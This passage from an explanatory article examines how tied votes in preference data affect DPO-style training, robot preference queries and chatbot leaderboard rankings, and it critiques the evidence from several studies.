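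They then trained one policy with the Rao-Kupper loss and another with ordinary DPO, and had a language model compare their responses. The Rao-Kupper policy won more often as the share of ties in the training data rose, and it won well over half of the comparisons when all the pairs were ties. But the all-ties result doesn't show that a policy learns anything useful from ties. If training starts from the reference policy, every gap is already zero, so the Rao-Kupper loss has no slope and the policy doesn't change. The experiment then compares the unchanged reference policy with one trained on nearly arbitrary labels, which shows only that forcing a choice between equal responses can do harm. A comparison with DPO trained without the ties would test whether a policy learns from them.

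### Does the gain come from the ties?

Guo and colleagues also put the Rao-Kupper model into DPO and call the result TODO. They trained two language models on 20,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, varying the share of ties from 0% to 30%. A pair counted as a tie if GPT-4 had given both responses the same score. The table shows the average score on six multiple-choice tests of knowledge and common sense.

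| Share of ties | Mistral 7B, DPO | Mistral 7B, TODO | Llama 3 8B, DPO | Llama 3 8B, TODO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 66.2 | 71.0 | 70.8 | 71.0 |
| 10% | 70.6 | 71.1 | 70.7 | 70.9 |
| 20% | 70.8 | 71.2 | 70.4 | 71.0 |
| 30% | 65.6 | 67.4 | 70.5 | 71.1 |

TODO beats DPO in every row, but its largest lead is on Mistral with no ties. Without ties, TODO's loss is $-\log\sigma(d-\alpha)$, which is ordinary DPO with a fixed margin, and a developer can add that margin without collecting any ties. Adding ties to TODO's training data changed the average by at most 0.2 points, except on Mistral with 30% ties, where the average fell by almost four points. Ordinary DPO on Mistral improved by more than four points with 10% or 20% ties, so ties don't always harm DPO.

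TODO's tie loss depends only on the gap. When the gap isn't zero, the loss pushes one response's probability up and the other's down. Guo and colleagues suggest that TODO lets a policy learn from the content of both tied responses, but the loss has no term that rewards raising both probabilities.

The most relevant result uses human votes. Chen and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both cite a lack of human-labeled ties as a limitation, but Guo and colleagues built a training set from Chatbot Arena votes, 17% of which were ties. They trained Mistral on 20,000 votes with and without ties and tested it on 1,500 others:

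| Method | Accuracy without ties | Accuracy with 17% ties |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 77.5% | 76.3% |
| TODO, α = 0.1 | 76.8% | 78.5% |
| TODO, α = 0.2 | 77.0% | 77.9% |
| TODO, α = 0.5 | 77.5% | 77.9% |
| TODO, α = 0.8 | 77.3% | 76.4% |

Ties raised TODO's accuracy by 1.7 points with α at 0.1 and by 0.3 points with α at 0.5, the value in the main experiments, but lowered it with α at 0.8. Each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.1 points, so the differences could be due to chance. Both training sets were the same size, so about 3,400 ties replaced clear votes, which made this a stricter test of ties than adding them to the clear votes would have been. Accuracy still didn't fall at the three smaller values of α, which fits the idea that a tie can be about as useful as a clear vote.

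None of the three studies estimated the threshold, α, from people's votes. TODO's main experiments used 0.5, Chen and colleagues used log 3, and Liu and colleagues used log 5. At these values, equal responses would tie 24%, 50% and 67% of the time, respectively. In TODO, a threshold of 1.2 made training diverge on three of the four datasets. In practice, developers tune α as a training setting, although in the Rao-Kupper model it is a property of the rater.

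### Asking easier questions

A developer who can choose which pairs to show people can also avoid most ties, which was the main aim of Bıyık and colleagues' work on robots. An older method, *volume removal*, picks the question whose answer will rule out the most reward functions. But when people can't report a tie, showing the same movement twice gets the best possible score under this method, even though the answer is useless.

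Their alternative scores a question by the robot's uncertainty about the answer minus the person's uncertainty. For two identical movements, both uncertainties are one bit, so the score is zero. If half of the plausible reward functions strongly favor one movement and half the other, the robot is uncertain but the person has little uncertainty, so the score is almost one bit. This is consistent with the earlier result that close pairs are the most informative about a gap, because that result is about refining the estimate of one gap, whereas the robot starts with many possible reward functions and can ask only a few questions.

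Bıyık and colleagues tested both methods on 100 simulated users in each of four environments. The new method learned faster with or without an "About Equal" option, and adding the option reduced wrong answers. But the simulated users followed the Rao-Kupper model, and the robot was given their threshold, so we can't tell from these tests whether real people's ties are as informative.

The human participants didn't have the "About Equal" option. Fifteen people compared movements in two simulations, and twelve did so with a physical robot. Each answered 15 questions from each method for every task. They rated the new method's questions as easier in all three tasks (p < 0.005), and in the two simulations they preferred the final behavior the new method learned (p < 0.05). In both simulations, they also reported being unable to tell the two movements apart significantly more often for volume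 removal. These reports are the closest the study comes to human ties, but the robot learned only from the forced choices.

### When ties change a ranking

On a leaderboard, the treatment of ties can change the order. Suppose chatbots X and Y have each had 100 votes against the same opponent:

| Chatbot | Wins | Ties | Losses | Win rate, ties dropped | Win rate, ties split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
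| X | 50 | 30 | 20 | 71% | 65% |
| Y | 30 | 60 | 10 | 75% | 60% |

Dropping ties puts Y first, and splitting them puts X first. The Rao-Kupper and Davidson models also put X first if both chatbots share one tie parameter, because Y's extra ties count as evidence that Y is close to the opponent. If each matchup has its own parameter, Davidson's model puts Y first, because the ties then don't affect the estimated gap between Y and the opponent.

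The right order depends on why Y had more ties. If voters asked both chatbots similar questions, as random matching should ensure over many votes, the extra ties probably mean that Y's answers are closer to the opponent's. If Y got easier questions, the extra ties are weak evidence about Y. The study of Arena draws in the previous section found that easy questions produce more draws, and that ignoring draws slightly improved predictions.

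### When should a tie count?

The same uncertainty affects training. Suppose 200 people compare two answers, and 75 choose A, 25 choose B and 100 answer "equal". If the people who answered "equal" didn't read the answers, we should ignore their votes, and the gap is log 3, or 1.10. But the Rao-Kupper model fits all 200 votes perfectly with a gap of 0.72 and a threshold of 1.23. We can't tell from the counts alone which gap is right. Dropping the ties overstates the gap by about half if the Rao-Kupper model is right, and using the model understates it by about a third if the people who answered "equal" didn't read the answers.

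Recording ties is most likely to help when attentive people compare answers to the same question and call them equal because they see little difference in quality. A reward model that isn't trained on such pairs can learn large differences where there are none. Ties are less useful when people couldn't decide or didn't care, because the loss would still pull the gap between the answers' rewards toward zero.

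Even a sincere tie doesn't show how good the answers are. DPO with ties would keep two terrible answers in their original proportions, although the developer would prefer the policy to produce neither. Arena's "both are bad" button lets voters mark such pairs, but merging those votes with "tie" votes loses this information.

Discarding ties is a reasonable default for most developers, because forcing a choice adds arbitrary labels and there is still little evidence that modeling ties works better. A better test would collect votes from people who have an "equal" button, then train on the same clear votes with the ties discarded, split or modeled. Repeating each run with several random seeds and judging the results by new human choices would show whether the ties themselves help.
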